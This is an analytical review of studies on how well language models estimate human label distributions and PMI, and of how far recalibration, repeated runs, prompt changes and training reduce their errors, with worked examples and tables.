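Woodrow and Piech also varied the number of labels in the list on GoEmotions. The PMI correlation fell from 0.56 with five labels to 0.47 with 20. (The 0.57 in the table above comes from the main comparison.) But the rank correlation for Claude's conditional probabilities rose from 0.27 with five labels to 0.33 with 25.

The lower PMI score must come from the conditional estimates, not from worse base rates. The base-rate prompt does not include the list, and the score also falls from 0.65 to 0.55 when the true base rates are used. Since the order of the conditional estimates improved, the likely explanation is their scale or a stronger lean towards common emotions. When more labels share the same total, a model may put more of its estimates close to zero, which spreads out their logarithms.

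The best list length therefore depends on the quantity a researcher wants. On GoEmotions, a long list is slightly better for ranking conditional probabilities and a short one is better for ranking PMI. On Words, the OTHER method scores about the same on PMI with five labels as with 25.

### When the base rate is the weak point

R describes the human data and not the model's errors, so a high R does not prove that the base rate is what most needs fixing. A fuller test would also do the reverse replacement, combining the true conditional probabilities with the model's base rates. Woodrow and Piech do not report this, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If the grounded base rates have the right spread and their errors are unrelated to the conditional probabilities, the expected correlation with PMI is

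(Var(log P(y|x)) + r × Var(log P(y))) / (Var(log P(y|x)) + Var(log P(y)))

where r is the correlation between the estimated and true log base rates. With Claude's rank correlations standing in for r, this gives about 0.79 on Words and 0.81 on GoEmotions. The GoEmotions figure drops to about 0.73 if the conditional estimates match the underlying shares but not the chance errors in the votes.

On Words, correcting the base rates helps more (0.88) than correcting the conditional estimates would (0.79). On GoEmotions, correcting the conditional estimates would probably help more (0.73 to 0.81, against 0.65), even though R is well above 1. The base rate is clearly the weak point on Words, where thousands of labels differ widely in frequency and the conditional estimates are reasonably informative. It is one of two weak points on GoEmotions and hardly matters on ChaosNLI. It also doesn't matter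 when a researcher ranks different texts for a single label, because every PMI then contains the same base rate.

The replacement test also does not distinguish errors in the order of the estimated base rates from errors in their scale, because it corrects both at once. Suppose two labels have base rates of 0.10 and 0.001 and conditional probabilities of 0.50 and 0.02. Their PMIs are 1.6 and 3.0. A model that estimates the base rates as 0.03 and 0.01 has them in the right order but too close together, and the PMIs become 2.8 and 0.7. A model that swaps the two base rates gets PMIs of 6.2 and −1.6. Both models put the PMIs in the wrong order, and substituting the true base rates would correct either one. To tell the two errors apart, a test has to rescale the model's own estimates without changing their order.

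## Testing whether recalibration removes the errors

Recalibration adjusts a model's estimates with a mapping fitted to human data. A mapping that never reverses the order of its inputs can correct calibration errors but not ranking errors, so its effect gives some idea of which kind matters more. Woodrow and Piech applied such a mapping to both the conditional probabilities and the base rates. With the OTHER prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's rank correlation with true PMI rose from 0.69 to 0.76 on Words and from 0.47 to 0.67 on GoEmotions, but fell from 0.82 to 0.81 on ChaosNLI. Woodrow and Piech draw different conclusions from these numbers in the two versions of their paper.

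### How isotonic regression works

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing mapping from estimates to human shares with the lowest squared error. The usual method, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, sorts the pairs by estimate and, wherever a human share is lower than the one before it, replaces both with their average. It repeats this until the values no longer decrease.

| Pair | Estimate | Human share | After the first pooling | Final value |
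|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.425 | 0.45 |
| F | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.45 |

C has a higher estimate than B but a lower human share, so both get their average, (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15. E and F are also out of order, and their average is 0.425. That is below D's 0.50, so D, E and F all get (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.45. The mean squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.012.

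In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) join the fitted values with straight lines to recalibrate a new estimate that falls between two old ones. An estimate of 0.42 would become 0.29, and anything from 0.50 to 0.90 would become 0.45. They used the method to check rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger, where it turned every forecast between 17% and 38% into 12.5%. Each range of estimates that gets a single value acts as a bin, but the data determine where it begins and ends. With ordinary bins, the calibration plot for one set of these forecasts changed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins.

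Dimitriadis and colleagues worked with events that either happen or don't. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends the approach to numerical targets, such as vote shares.

Isotonic regression picks the non-decreasing mapping with the lowest squared error on the pairs used to fit it. Leaving every estimate unchanged is also a non-decreasing mapping, so isotonic regression can't increase the squared error on those pairs. Testing whether recalibration helps therefore requires other pairs.

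### How recalibration can reorder PMI

Isotonic regression can create ties within a single set of estimates, but it doesn't otherwise change their order. F still has a higher value than A, B and C, but is now tied with D and E. These ties raise the rank correlation in the table from 0.77 to 0.93, because the algorithm pools exactly those pairs that were in the wrong order. On new pairs, ties can also erase correct distinctions.

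PMI is different because it combines two sets of estimates, conditional probabilities and base rates. The next table shows the effect of recalibrating only the conditional probabilities for two pairs. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio in the last two columns.

| Pair | Conditional probability, before | Conditional probability, after | Base rate | Ratio, before | Ratio, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
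| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 15 | 2.5 |

Label A has a higher conditional probability than label B both before and after recalibration, but B has the higher PMI before and A has it after. A's base rate is 5 times B's, so A has the higher PMI only if its conditional probability is more than 5 times B's. It is 3 times B's before recalibration and 10 times B's after. If the recalibrated probabilities are closer to the human shares, recalibration has removed a ranking error in PMI by correcting a calibration error in the conditional probabilities.

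Only some calibration errors show up in PMI rankings. If the logarithms of both the conditional probabilities and the base rates are twice as spread out as they should be, every difference in PMI doubles and the order stays the same. The order depends on the spread of one relative to the other. If one varies far more than the other, it largely determines the order, and changing its scale has little effect.

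### The recalibration experiment

Woodrow and Piech fitted isotonic regression on the 200 pairs per dataset they had used to develop the prompts, and tested it on the other 500. They recalibrated either the conditional probabilities alone or the base rates as well. The table shows rank correlations with true PMI. The OTHER rows use lists of 25 labels and the grounded base-rate prompt, and the direct-prompt rows use the open base-rate prompt.

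| Dataset and prompt | Claude, before | Claude, conditional only | Claude, both | GPT-5.2, before | GPT-5.2, conditional only | GPT-5.2, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, direct | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Words, OTHER | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| ChaosNLI, direct | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ChaosNLI, OTHER | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
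| GoEmotions, direct | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| GoEmotions, OTHER | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Recalibrating both quantities raises all eight scores on Words and GoEmotions. On ChaosNLI, three scores fall slightly and one stays the same. The scores before recalibration have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so chance probably doesn't explain gains of about 0.2, but it could explain much of a gain of 0.02.

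Nearly all the improvement comes from recalibrating the conditional probabilities. On Words, recalibrating the base rates as well changes no score by more than 0.01. On GoEmotions, it raises GPT-5.2's score by 0.05 with the OTHER prompt and lowers it by 0.05 with the direct prompt.

For Claude on GoEmotions, switching from the direct prompt to the OTHER prompt raised the score by 0.07, from 0.40 to 0.47. Recalibrating the direct prompt's answers instead raised it by 0.17. A researcher who already has 200 labelled pairs would therefore have gained more from recalibration than from the OTHER prompt, and most from using both.

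### Whether the gains are modest

In the May 2026 version, Woodrow and Piech described the gains as "modest and inconsistent" and concluded that ranking errors are the primary bottleneck. In the revised version, they report the same numbers but conclude that calibration contributes meaningfully. They identify base rates in the abstract as the primary bottleneck on two of the three datasets.

The ChaosNLI results can't help decide between the two readings. Base rates vary so little there that PMI gives nearly the same order as the conditional probabilities, whose order isotonic regression can't change except by creating ties. The scores would have stayed about the same even if the conditional probabilities had been badly calibrated. The conditional probabilities may well have been, since the direct prompt's calibration slope for Claude was only 0.48.

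On Words, recalibrating with the OTHER prompt gained 0.07 for Claude and 0.05 for GPT-5.2. Using the true base rates gained more, bringing both models to 0.85. True base rates correct the order as well as the scale, so the difference suggests that much of the problem lies in the order of the estimated base rates. The comparison is not clean, because base rates dominate PMI on this dataset and rescaling them could hardly have changed the ranking. Still, the first version's emphasis on ranking errors and the revised version's emphasis on base rates are compatible here, since the model's estimated base rates seem to be in the wrong order.

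Recalibration produced more than a modest gain on GoEmotions, raising the OTHER prompt's score by 0.20 with Claude and 0.24 with GPT-5.2. If half of the variance in the log shares is sampling noise, even perfect estimates would score only about 0.93. Recalibration therefore closed a little under half of the gap between the original scores and that ceiling. On Words, where the ceiling is higher, it closed about a quarter.

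The revised reading fits the table better. Ranking errors probably still account for most of the remaining shortfall, and the low rank correlations of Claude's conditional probabilities (0.50 on Words and 0.33 on GoEmotions) are direct evidence of them. But the table does not support treating calibration as a minor issue, because the gains from recalibration are large on one dataset and could not have appeared on another.

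### Why GoEmotions gained so much

With recalibrated estimates, Claude scored 0.67 on GoEmotions. That is higher than the 0.55 it reached when the true base rates replaced its own, but below the 0.77 from ranking pairs by true base rate alone. A likely explanation is that the conditional estimates were so spread out that they outweighed the base rates. Recalibration reduced that spread, which gave the base rates more influence on the ranking.

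Woodrow and Piech did not test this explanation, but their figures allow a rough check. Let σ_c and σ_b be the standard deviations of the true log conditional probabilities and log base rates, and s the standard deviation of the model's log conditional estimates. Let r_c and r_b be the correlations of the two sets of estimates with the true values. If the estimated base rates have the right spread, and the conditional probabilities and their estimates are unrelated to the base rates, the expected correlation with PMI is

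(r_c × s × σ_c + r_b × σ_b²) / √((s² + σ_b²)(σ_c² + σ_b²))

All of these are available except s. With the true base rates, r_b is 1, and the formula gives Claude's score of 0.55 if s is about 1.7. The human shares have a standard deviation of 0.53, so Claude's estimates would be about three times too spread out. For GPT-5.2, s is 2.1, so its estimates would be four times too spread out.

These values of s are then used to predict the scores obtained with the model's own base rates. Ideal recalibration shrinks the spread of each set of estimates to the correlation between the estimates and the true values, multiplied by the spread of the true values. For Claude's conditional estimates, this is 0.33 × 0.534, or 0.176.

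| GoEmotions, OTHER prompt | Claude, predicted | Claude, actual | GPT-5.2, predicted | GPT-5.2, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Conditional only | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The predictions are close, and they suggest that the problem was mainly one of scale. Shrinking Claude's conditional estimates until their spread matches that of the human shares would raise the predicted score from 0.45 to 0.63. Shrinking them further to compensate for their weak ranking would add only 0.02.

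The formula works less well elsewhere. For Claude's direct prompt on GoEmotions, it predicts a score of 0.39 after the conditional estimates are recalibrated, but the actual score is 0.56. One reason may be that the correlation for the openly elicited base rates, 0.44, is very uncertain and weights all 28 emotions equally, whereas common emotions can appear in many of the tested pairs. On Words, the formula predicts less than half of the gain with the OTHER prompt. The conditional estimates may also have favored common labels, and flattening them would reduce that error too. The explanation is therefore plausible but unproven.

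Ranking the pairs by estimated base rate alone would show whether the recalibrated conditional estimates add anything. The expected score is about 0.57, which is the score for true base rates (0.77) multiplied by Claude's base-rate correlation (0.74). If the actual score were close to 0.67, the recalibrated conditional estimates would be adding almost nothing. A second useful test would combine the recalibrated conditional estimates with the true base rates. If flattening explains the gain, this should raise the score from 0.55 to at least about 0.77.

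A further limitation of the base-rate results for GoEmotions is that the 200 pairs used for fitting and the 500 used for testing draw on the same 28 emotions, although no pair appears in both sets. The mapping is therefore fitted to the true base rates of many of the labels on which it is tested, and can assign equal values to labels that the model had put in the wrong order. A researcher who knew these base rates could use them directly instead of recalibrating the model's. On Words, which has more than 10,000 labels, a mapping fitted to 200 pairs is useful because it also applies to words outside the sample.

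### Recalibrating emotion labels

Two other studies measured how recalibration changes the distance between a model's estimates and the full human distribution. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four language models label each of 2,000 GoEmotions comments 40 times at several temperatures. They used the share of runs that returned each emotion as the model's estimate. They then rescaled the human shares to add up to 1 and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between those shares and the model's estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

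They compared isotonic regression with temperature scaling and with a bias correction that subtracts the average amount by which a model overpredicts each emotion. They fitted each correction on four fifths of the comments and tested it on the rest, rotating until every comment had been in the test set.

| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
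| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models, more than either alternative did, but increased it by 4% for Qwen. RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on GoEmotions, had a divergence of 0.299, far lower than any of the four recalibrated models. Some of this advantage may come from memorization, because Inoshita and colleagues sampled from a dataset that includes the comments RoBERTa was trained on.

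Much of the improvement came from correcting how often the models used each emotion overall. Bias correction alone achieved almost four fifths of isotonic regression's reduction for GPT-5.4-mini and Llama, and about two fifths for Claude. GPT-5.4-mini's rate was 18 percentage points too high for disapproval and 12 points too low for neutral. Qwen's rates were closer to the human ones except for neutral, so there was less to correct.

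Inoshita and colleagues fitted a separate mapping for each emotion. Recalibration can therefore reverse the order of two emotions for the same comment, although it can't reverse the order of two comments for the same emotion. For example, if a model gives a comment probabilities of 0.5 for disapproval and 0.3 for neutral, recalibration might change them to 0.2 and 0.4. This lets separate mappings correct some ranking errors that a single mapping could not.

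They interpret the lower divergence as evidence that the models preserve information about the order of human judgements. The lower divergence alone doesn't show this, because moving every estimate towards an emotion's average frequency can reduce divergence even if the estimates rank the comments randomly. Their rank correlations are better evidence. Across comments, the correlation between human and model shares ranged from 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude but only from 0.05 to 0.18 for realization. Isotonic regression can move the realization estimates closer to the average, but it can't make them informative.

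The remaining divergence also comes partly from noise in the human votes, especially since Inoshita and colleagues oversampled comments on which no two raters agreed. These made up a quarter of their sample, compared with 6.3% of the full dataset.

### Recalibrating judgements of cyberbullying

Recalibration appears more effective in a study of how severe people consider cyberbullying. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) used 9,553 Instagram comments, each rated by five annotators. They kept only the ratings of mild, moderate or severe and compared the annotators' distribution with a model's, using a Brier score that sums the squared differences across the three labels.

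Their main model was a DeBERTa classifier rather than a prompted language model. They had trained this smaller model on the majority label for each comment, which encourages a model to be confident even when people are divided. The classifier's Brier score was 0.294. The best possible score was about 0.069 rather than zero, because five votes are a noisy sample of what a larger group would say.

Temperature scaling fitted to the majority labels lowered the score to 0.182, halfway to that floor. A 12-parameter mapping fitted to the human distributions lowered it to 0.144, or 67% of the way. Retraining the model on the human distributions before applying the same kind of mapping lowered it only slightly further, to 0.137.

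The 12-number mapping takes the logarithms of the three probabilities, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each and converts the results back into probabilities. It is not isotonic regression, and it can change the order of the labels. A single temperature fitted to the human distributions keeps the order within each comment and still achieved 0.161, or 59% of the way, so most of the improvement came from making the probabilities for each comment less extreme.

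The choice of correction mattered less on two other datasets. On irony, temperature scaling and the larger mapping both covered 63% of the distance to the floor. On abuse directed at chatbots, temperature scaling covered 27% and the larger mapping covered 22%, so the 67% figure is not typical of recalibration.

Bisharat and colleagues also prompted two language models without training them on the task and recalibrated their token probabilities. Before recalibration, GPT-4o-mini was extremely overconfident, giving its top label an average probability of 0.96. The 12-number mapping brought its score to 0.160 and Qwen3.6-27B's from 0.342 to 0.149. These scores are close to the trained classifier's, but a much simpler method scored 0.154, better than recalibrated GPT-4o-mini and only slightly worse than recalibrated Qwen. This method used only the trained classifier's top label and always returned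 the average human distribution for comments with that label.

The recalibration mapping did equally well whether Bisharat and colleagues fitted it to one vote per comment or to all five, because it draws on thousands of comments at once. One can also fit isotonic regression to single votes coded as 1 or 0. If votes are expensive, it may therefore be better to fit the mapping to one vote on each of many texts than to many votes on a few. However, measuring how well a model ranks texts by their human shares still requires several votes per text.

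### How the metric affects the verdict

The same recalibration can look very successful or almost useless depending on the measure. The table shows this for the cyberbullying classifier.

| Measure | Before | After the 12-number mapping | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.294 | 0.144 | −51% |
| Total variation distance (lower is better) | 0.318 | 0.233 | −27% |
| Macro-F1 (higher is better) | 0.685 | 0.682 | −0.4% |

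The Brier score improves most because it squares errors, which gives extra weight to the large errors of an overconfident model. Total variation measures misplaced probability without squaring it. Macro-F1 depends only on how well the top label matches the majority vote, and recalibration rarely changed the top label.

Recalibration also gave the model little new information about which comments divide people. For the model trained on human distributions, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement rose only from 0.117 to 0.143. Noise in the five votes lowers both figures but doesn't change this conclusion.

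A drop in squared error does not even show that the original problem was one of calibration. The split of the squared error described earlier requires grouping the estimates. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this by using isotonic regression:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is how much isotonic regression lowers the score. Uncertainty is the score from giving every case the average value. Discrimination is how much lower the recalibrated estimates score than that constant. The next table shows these three parts of the mean squared error for the two invented models from the first section and for the six pairs above.

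| Estimates | Spearman correlation | Squared error | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, right order but doubled | 1.00 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Model 2, right values on the wrong pairs | −0.60 | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0 | 0.018 |
| The six pairs | 0.77 | 0.083 | 0.071 | 0.029 | 0.041 |

Isotonic regression removes all of Model 1's squared error. It also removes 68% of Model 2's, even though Model 2's only fault is the order of its estimates, because it replaces them all with the average. Discrimination distinguishes the two models, since it is as high as possible for Model 1 and zero for Model 2.

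If a study reports only the fall in distance, readers therefore cannot tell whether recalibration revealed useful information or only made poor estimates less extreme. Comparing the recalibrated estimates with a constant distribution would help to answer this, but Inoshita and colleagues do not report such a comparison. The simple lookup in the cyberbullying study is a similar test, and it suggests that the two prompted models' recalibrated probabilities contained little information beyond what a good guess at the top label provides.

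Woodrow and Piech used rank correlation, which has the opposite weakness. Correcting the scale of the conditional probabilities doesn't improve it unless the correction happens to reorder the PMI values. Had they also reported the squared error of the conditional probabilities, recalibration might have looked much more effective on ChaosNLI. The right measure depends on how someone will use the estimates, because better scale only helps a researcher who needs the actual percentages rather than just their order.

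The metric can also change which model seems best before recalibration. Inoshita and colleagues had the same four models rate sentences from 1 to 5 on three emotional dimensions, including pleasantness. Qwen had the smallest average error across the three dimensions, at 0.412, compared with 0.512 for GPT-5.4-mini. But Qwen's ratings varied only about half as much as people's, which kept it from making large errors. On pleasantness, its correlation with the human ratings was 0.49, while GPT-5.4-mini's was 0.67. Linear rescaling could reduce GPT-5.4-mini's error on that dimension but could not raise Qwen's correlation, so GPT-5.4-mini has more to gain from recalibration there.

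## Testing whether repetition, examples or training remove the errors

Recalibration cannot improve the order of a model's conditional probabilities. Asking the same question many times and averaging the answers can, but only where random variation between answers caused the wrong order. Woodrow and Piech found that averaging made almost no difference on word associations. GPT-5.2's estimates had a rank correlation with the human shares of about 0.43 in a single run and 0.44 when averaged over ten runs.

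### Telling random errors from systematic ones

A model's estimate varies from run to run around some average. This variation is random error, and averaging many runs removes it. Any gap between the average and the human share is systematic error, which repetition does not remove.

Random and systematic errors can both lower the correlation with people, so telling them apart also requires comparing the runs with each other. If the errors are random, the order of the pairs changes from run to run, and the runs agree only as far as they all reflect the human shares. If the errors are systematic, the runs agree with each other much better than they agree with people.

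The reasoning behind the noise ceiling for human votes also gives the benefit of averaging k runs:

r_k = r₁ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r_run))

Here r₁ is the correlation between a single run and the human shares, and r_run is the correlation between two runs. If all the errors were random, two runs would have only the human shares in common, and r_run would be 0.43 × 0.43, or 0.18. The table compares that case with what Woodrow and Piech observed, an r_run of 0.86.

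| Number of runs | Expected correlation with people if r_run is 0.18 | Expected correlation with people if r_run is 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.46 |

The formula, like the noise ceiling, is only approximate for ranks. It also ignores noise in the human votes, which would keep even the values in the middle column below 1.

### Ten runs of the same question

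Woodrow and Piech gave GPT-5.2 the direct prompt for 50 word pairs, ten times each. They switched off caching so that the service computed a new answer every time. The rank correlation between pairs of runs averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The correlation with the human shares ranged from 0.38 to 0.48 across the ten runs.

Averaging raised the score from 0.43 to 0.44, and could have raised it to about 0.46 at most. The gap between 0.86 and 0.43 matters more, because it means GPT-5.2 gave nearly the same wrong order each time. Most of its ranking errors on these pairs were therefore systematic.

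The estimates were less stable across runs than their ranking. For a typical pair, the standard deviation across runs was 35% of the average estimate, so an estimate averaging 0.10 would often come out as 0.07 or 0.13. This hardly affects the ranking because the estimates for different pairs differ by much more. But it adds random variation of about 0.34 nats to the PMI from a single run, which averaging ten runs would cut to about 0.11. Repetition is therefore more useful for estimating the value for a particular pair than for ranking pairs.

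The experiment used one model, one prompt, one dataset and 50 pairs. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.44 is roughly 0.18 to 0.64, and on the full 500 pairs the correlation was 0.33 with the same model and prompt. The correlation between runs is more certain, with an interval of about 0.77 to 0.92. Even the lower end of that interval is far above 0.18, so the conclusion holds for this setting despite the small sample.

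The result may not carry over to the OTHER prompt, which draws random filler labels. Repeating that prompt with new fillers each time would also average out the effects of an unlucky list, so it might help more than repeating the direct prompt did. Woodrow and Piech did not test this.

### How much repeated judgments are worth elsewhere

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found a similar pattern in a different task. They had seven open-weight models judge whether a proposed answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer, with ten judgments per item under each of three prompts. They then measured how strongly the judgments of an item correlated, separately for right and wrong answers because pooling them would have inflated the correlation.

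If this correlation is ρ, then k judgments contain as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judgments. With more repetition, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. The table shows three of the models on VerifyBench, the easier of the benchmark's two parts, using the benchmark's original prompt.

| Model | ρ | 3 judgments | 10 judgments | 20 judgments | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
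| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.72 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.88 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.14 |

We can make a comparable calculation for GPT-5.2 by removing what its runs have in common with the human shares. The correlation between the remaining errors is (0.86 − 0.43²) / (1 − 0.43²), or 0.83. Ten runs therefore give about as much information as 1.2 independent runs, and more runs add almost nothing.

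Zhang and Martinez also tested whether a few human labels could make up for a model's poor judgments. Where a model barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, labelling 5% of the items reduced the error in the estimated share of right answers from 0.286 to 0.030. Their sampling method kept the proportion of right answers among the labelled items close to the true one, so a random sample would have helped less. As with recalibration, the labels corrected the overall estimate but did not supply the missing information about individual items, so the ranking of the unlabelled items did not improve. Its AUROC was 0.65 without labels, 0.52 with 5% of items labelled and 0.65 with half labelled.

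### A repeated error is not always missing knowledge

In the first version of their paper, Woodrow and Piech concluded that the systematic errors point to limits in what the model has learned about the human distribution rather than to sensitivity to the prompt. Repeating one prompt cannot establish this, because an error caused by how the model interprets the prompt would recur each time.

For example, a model might judge how closely two words are related instead of how often people give one as their first response to the other. It would then overrate TREE, which Florida students seldom gave as a response to APPLE. The error would recur in all ten runs, even if the model could predict the students' answers correctly when asked another way.

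The prompt seems to matter for Claude Sonnet 4. On the full set of word pairs, its rank correlation rose from 0.35 with the direct prompt to 0.50 with the OTHER prompt and 25 labels. The model therefore had some of the knowledge it needed, but that knowledge did not affect its answers to the direct prompt. GPT-5.2, the model in the repeated-run experiment, improved only from 0.33 to 0.38, so missing knowledge remains a plausible explanation for its errors.

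Errors from two other causes would also look systematic. First, the human shares contain chance errors, which stay the same however often the model answers. Correcting for them would raise the averaged correlation from 0.44 to between 0.48 and 0.56. Second, the model's answers may describe a different population from the Florida students.

Separating errors that depend on a prompt's wording from other errors requires varying the wording as well as repeating it. If estimates averaged over several wordings agree better with human judgments, some of the systematic error came from the individual prompts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that changes in wording generally affect a model's labels most on texts that human coders also find hard to classify, although Mistral's model was an exception. On those texts, the share of coders who choose a given label is far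 from 0 and 1, so a single wording is a particularly weak basis for estimating it.

### Examples and other changes to the prompt

Woodrow and Piech tested five changes to the direct prompt on 80 pairs from Words and 80 from ChaosNLI. Two of the changes added examples, three in one version (3-shot) and eight in the other (8-shot). The paper names the other three changes without describing them. Judging by their names, "generate-then-rank" makes the model produce possible answers before ranking them, "log-scale prior" tells it about orders of magnitude, and "distribution-aware" draws its attention to the distribution of human answers. The table shows rank correlations with the human conditional probabilities.

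| Prompt | Words, GPT-5.2 | Words, Claude | ChaosNLI, GPT-5.2 | ChaosNLI, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Generate-then-rank | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Log-scale prior | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 3-shot | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 8-shot | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Distribution-aware | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

On Words, Claude did better with three examples than with none, but worse with eight. GPT-5.2 did the opposite. Chance could easily produce this pattern, since the standard errors are 0.09 to 0.10. There is also no obvious reason why the best number of examples should differ between the two models.

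The test was too small to detect moderate improvements. If the scores for two prompts have a correlation of 0.5 across repeated samples of pairs, the difference between them on Words has a standard error of about 0.095, and the true difference would have to be about 0.27 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the correlation is 0.8, it would still have to be about 0.17. On the full 500 pairs, switching Claude from the direct prompt to the OTHER prompt with five labels raised its score by 0.10, and this smaller test would probably have missed that gain.

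Only the distribution-aware prompt had a consistent effect, lowering all four scores by 0.08 to 0.18. The four results are not independent, because both models answered the same questions, but the largest drop is more than twice its likely standard error. Describing the task more explicitly as one about distributions can therefore make the ranking worse.

The table does not support Woodrow and Piech's further claim that the scores varied less between prompts than between models. Across prompts, GPT-5.2's scores on Words span 0.15 and Claude's span 0.17, but the two models differ by only 0.05 with the unmodified prompt.

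The results therefore rule out a very large benefit from the examples used here, but a smaller, useful benefit is still possible. The test did not include GoEmotions, where the conditional estimates were weakest and examples might have shown the model how annotators use labels such as "realization". It also did not measure scale, although examples with human shares could teach a model how extreme its estimates should be.

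### Whether different models make the same errors

Averaging several models can remove systematic errors specific to one of them. Suppose two models each have a correlation of 0.43 with people and 0.60 with each other, and their estimates have the same spread. Their average would have a correlation of 0.48 with people, which is higher than we would expect from averaging any number of GPT-5.2 runs. Woodrow and Piech do not report how closely GPT-5.2 and Claude agree, but they could calculate this from the answers they already have.

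Averaging labels across models helps less when the models make the same errors. Li and colleagues averaged the labels of 32 models, and the result matched human vote shares only about as well as two to four human votes would. If the models' errors were unrelated, averaging would leave about 3% of the error variance. It left 34% to 44% on the three ChaosNLI tasks, and 57% when a different set of 32 models judged whether online comments were toxic.

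Adding more models would hardly help. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would be worth 2.4 to 4.0 human votes on the ChaosNLI tasks, and that the 32 models already achieve at least 94% of that value.

Most of the shared error varied from item to item. A constant tendency to use some labels too often or too rarely accounted for only 11%, 5% and 0.1% of the panel's squared error on the three tasks. Correcting the overall frequency of each label would therefore leave most of the error in place.

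Part of the shared error, however, arises because Li and colleagues asked each model for a single label. Even models with perfect estimates of the human shares might all return the majority label. On an item that splits people 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a panel that did so would have a squared error of 0.26 (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1²), about the same as two human votes. The study is strong evidence that models' labels contain much the same errors, but weaker evidence about models that state probabilities.

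Changing the order of the options changed some labels but did not make the errors much more independent. In 86 of 91 model-task combinations, the model's errors remained more strongly related to those of the other models than they would have been if the same number of labels had changed independently.

Choosing models that make different errors worked better. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them with such models. The new panels were more accurate and closer to the human distribution in all eight cases, even though the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and they chose and scored the panels on the same items, which tends to exaggerate such gains.

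### Training a model to rank probabilities

Training can give a model new information about human judgments, so it could remove systematic errors that remain after repetition. In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models to estimate how likely a statement is in a given context. Their main human data came from UNLI, a dataset in which people rated how likely one sentence is to be true given another. These ratings differ from vote shares, but predicting either requires a model to estimate degrees of probability.

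Their models choose between numbered bins that cover the range from 0 to 1. During training, the target is a narrow bell curve centred on the human rating and spread over neighbouring bins. The estimate is the average of the bin values, weighted by the probability the model gives each bin. These estimates are finer-grained than stated probabilities, which tend to cluster at round numbers.

Wang and colleagues then added about two kinds of further data: probabilities generated by other language models, and pairs of statements for which they knew only which one was more likely. For each such pair, the training penalty is

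max(0, δ − (estimate for the likelier statement − estimate for the other))

With a margin δ of 0.1, correctly ordered estimates of 0.40 and 0.35 incur a penalty of 0.05, which disappears once the gap reaches 0.1. The table shows rank correlations on UNLI and on Circa, where the task is to estimate how likely an indirect reply is to mean yes.

| Method | UNLI | Circa |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, prompt only | 0.63 | 0.66 |
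| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on human ratings | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| The same, with generated probabilities added | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| The same, with ranked pairs also added | 0.81 | 0.75 |

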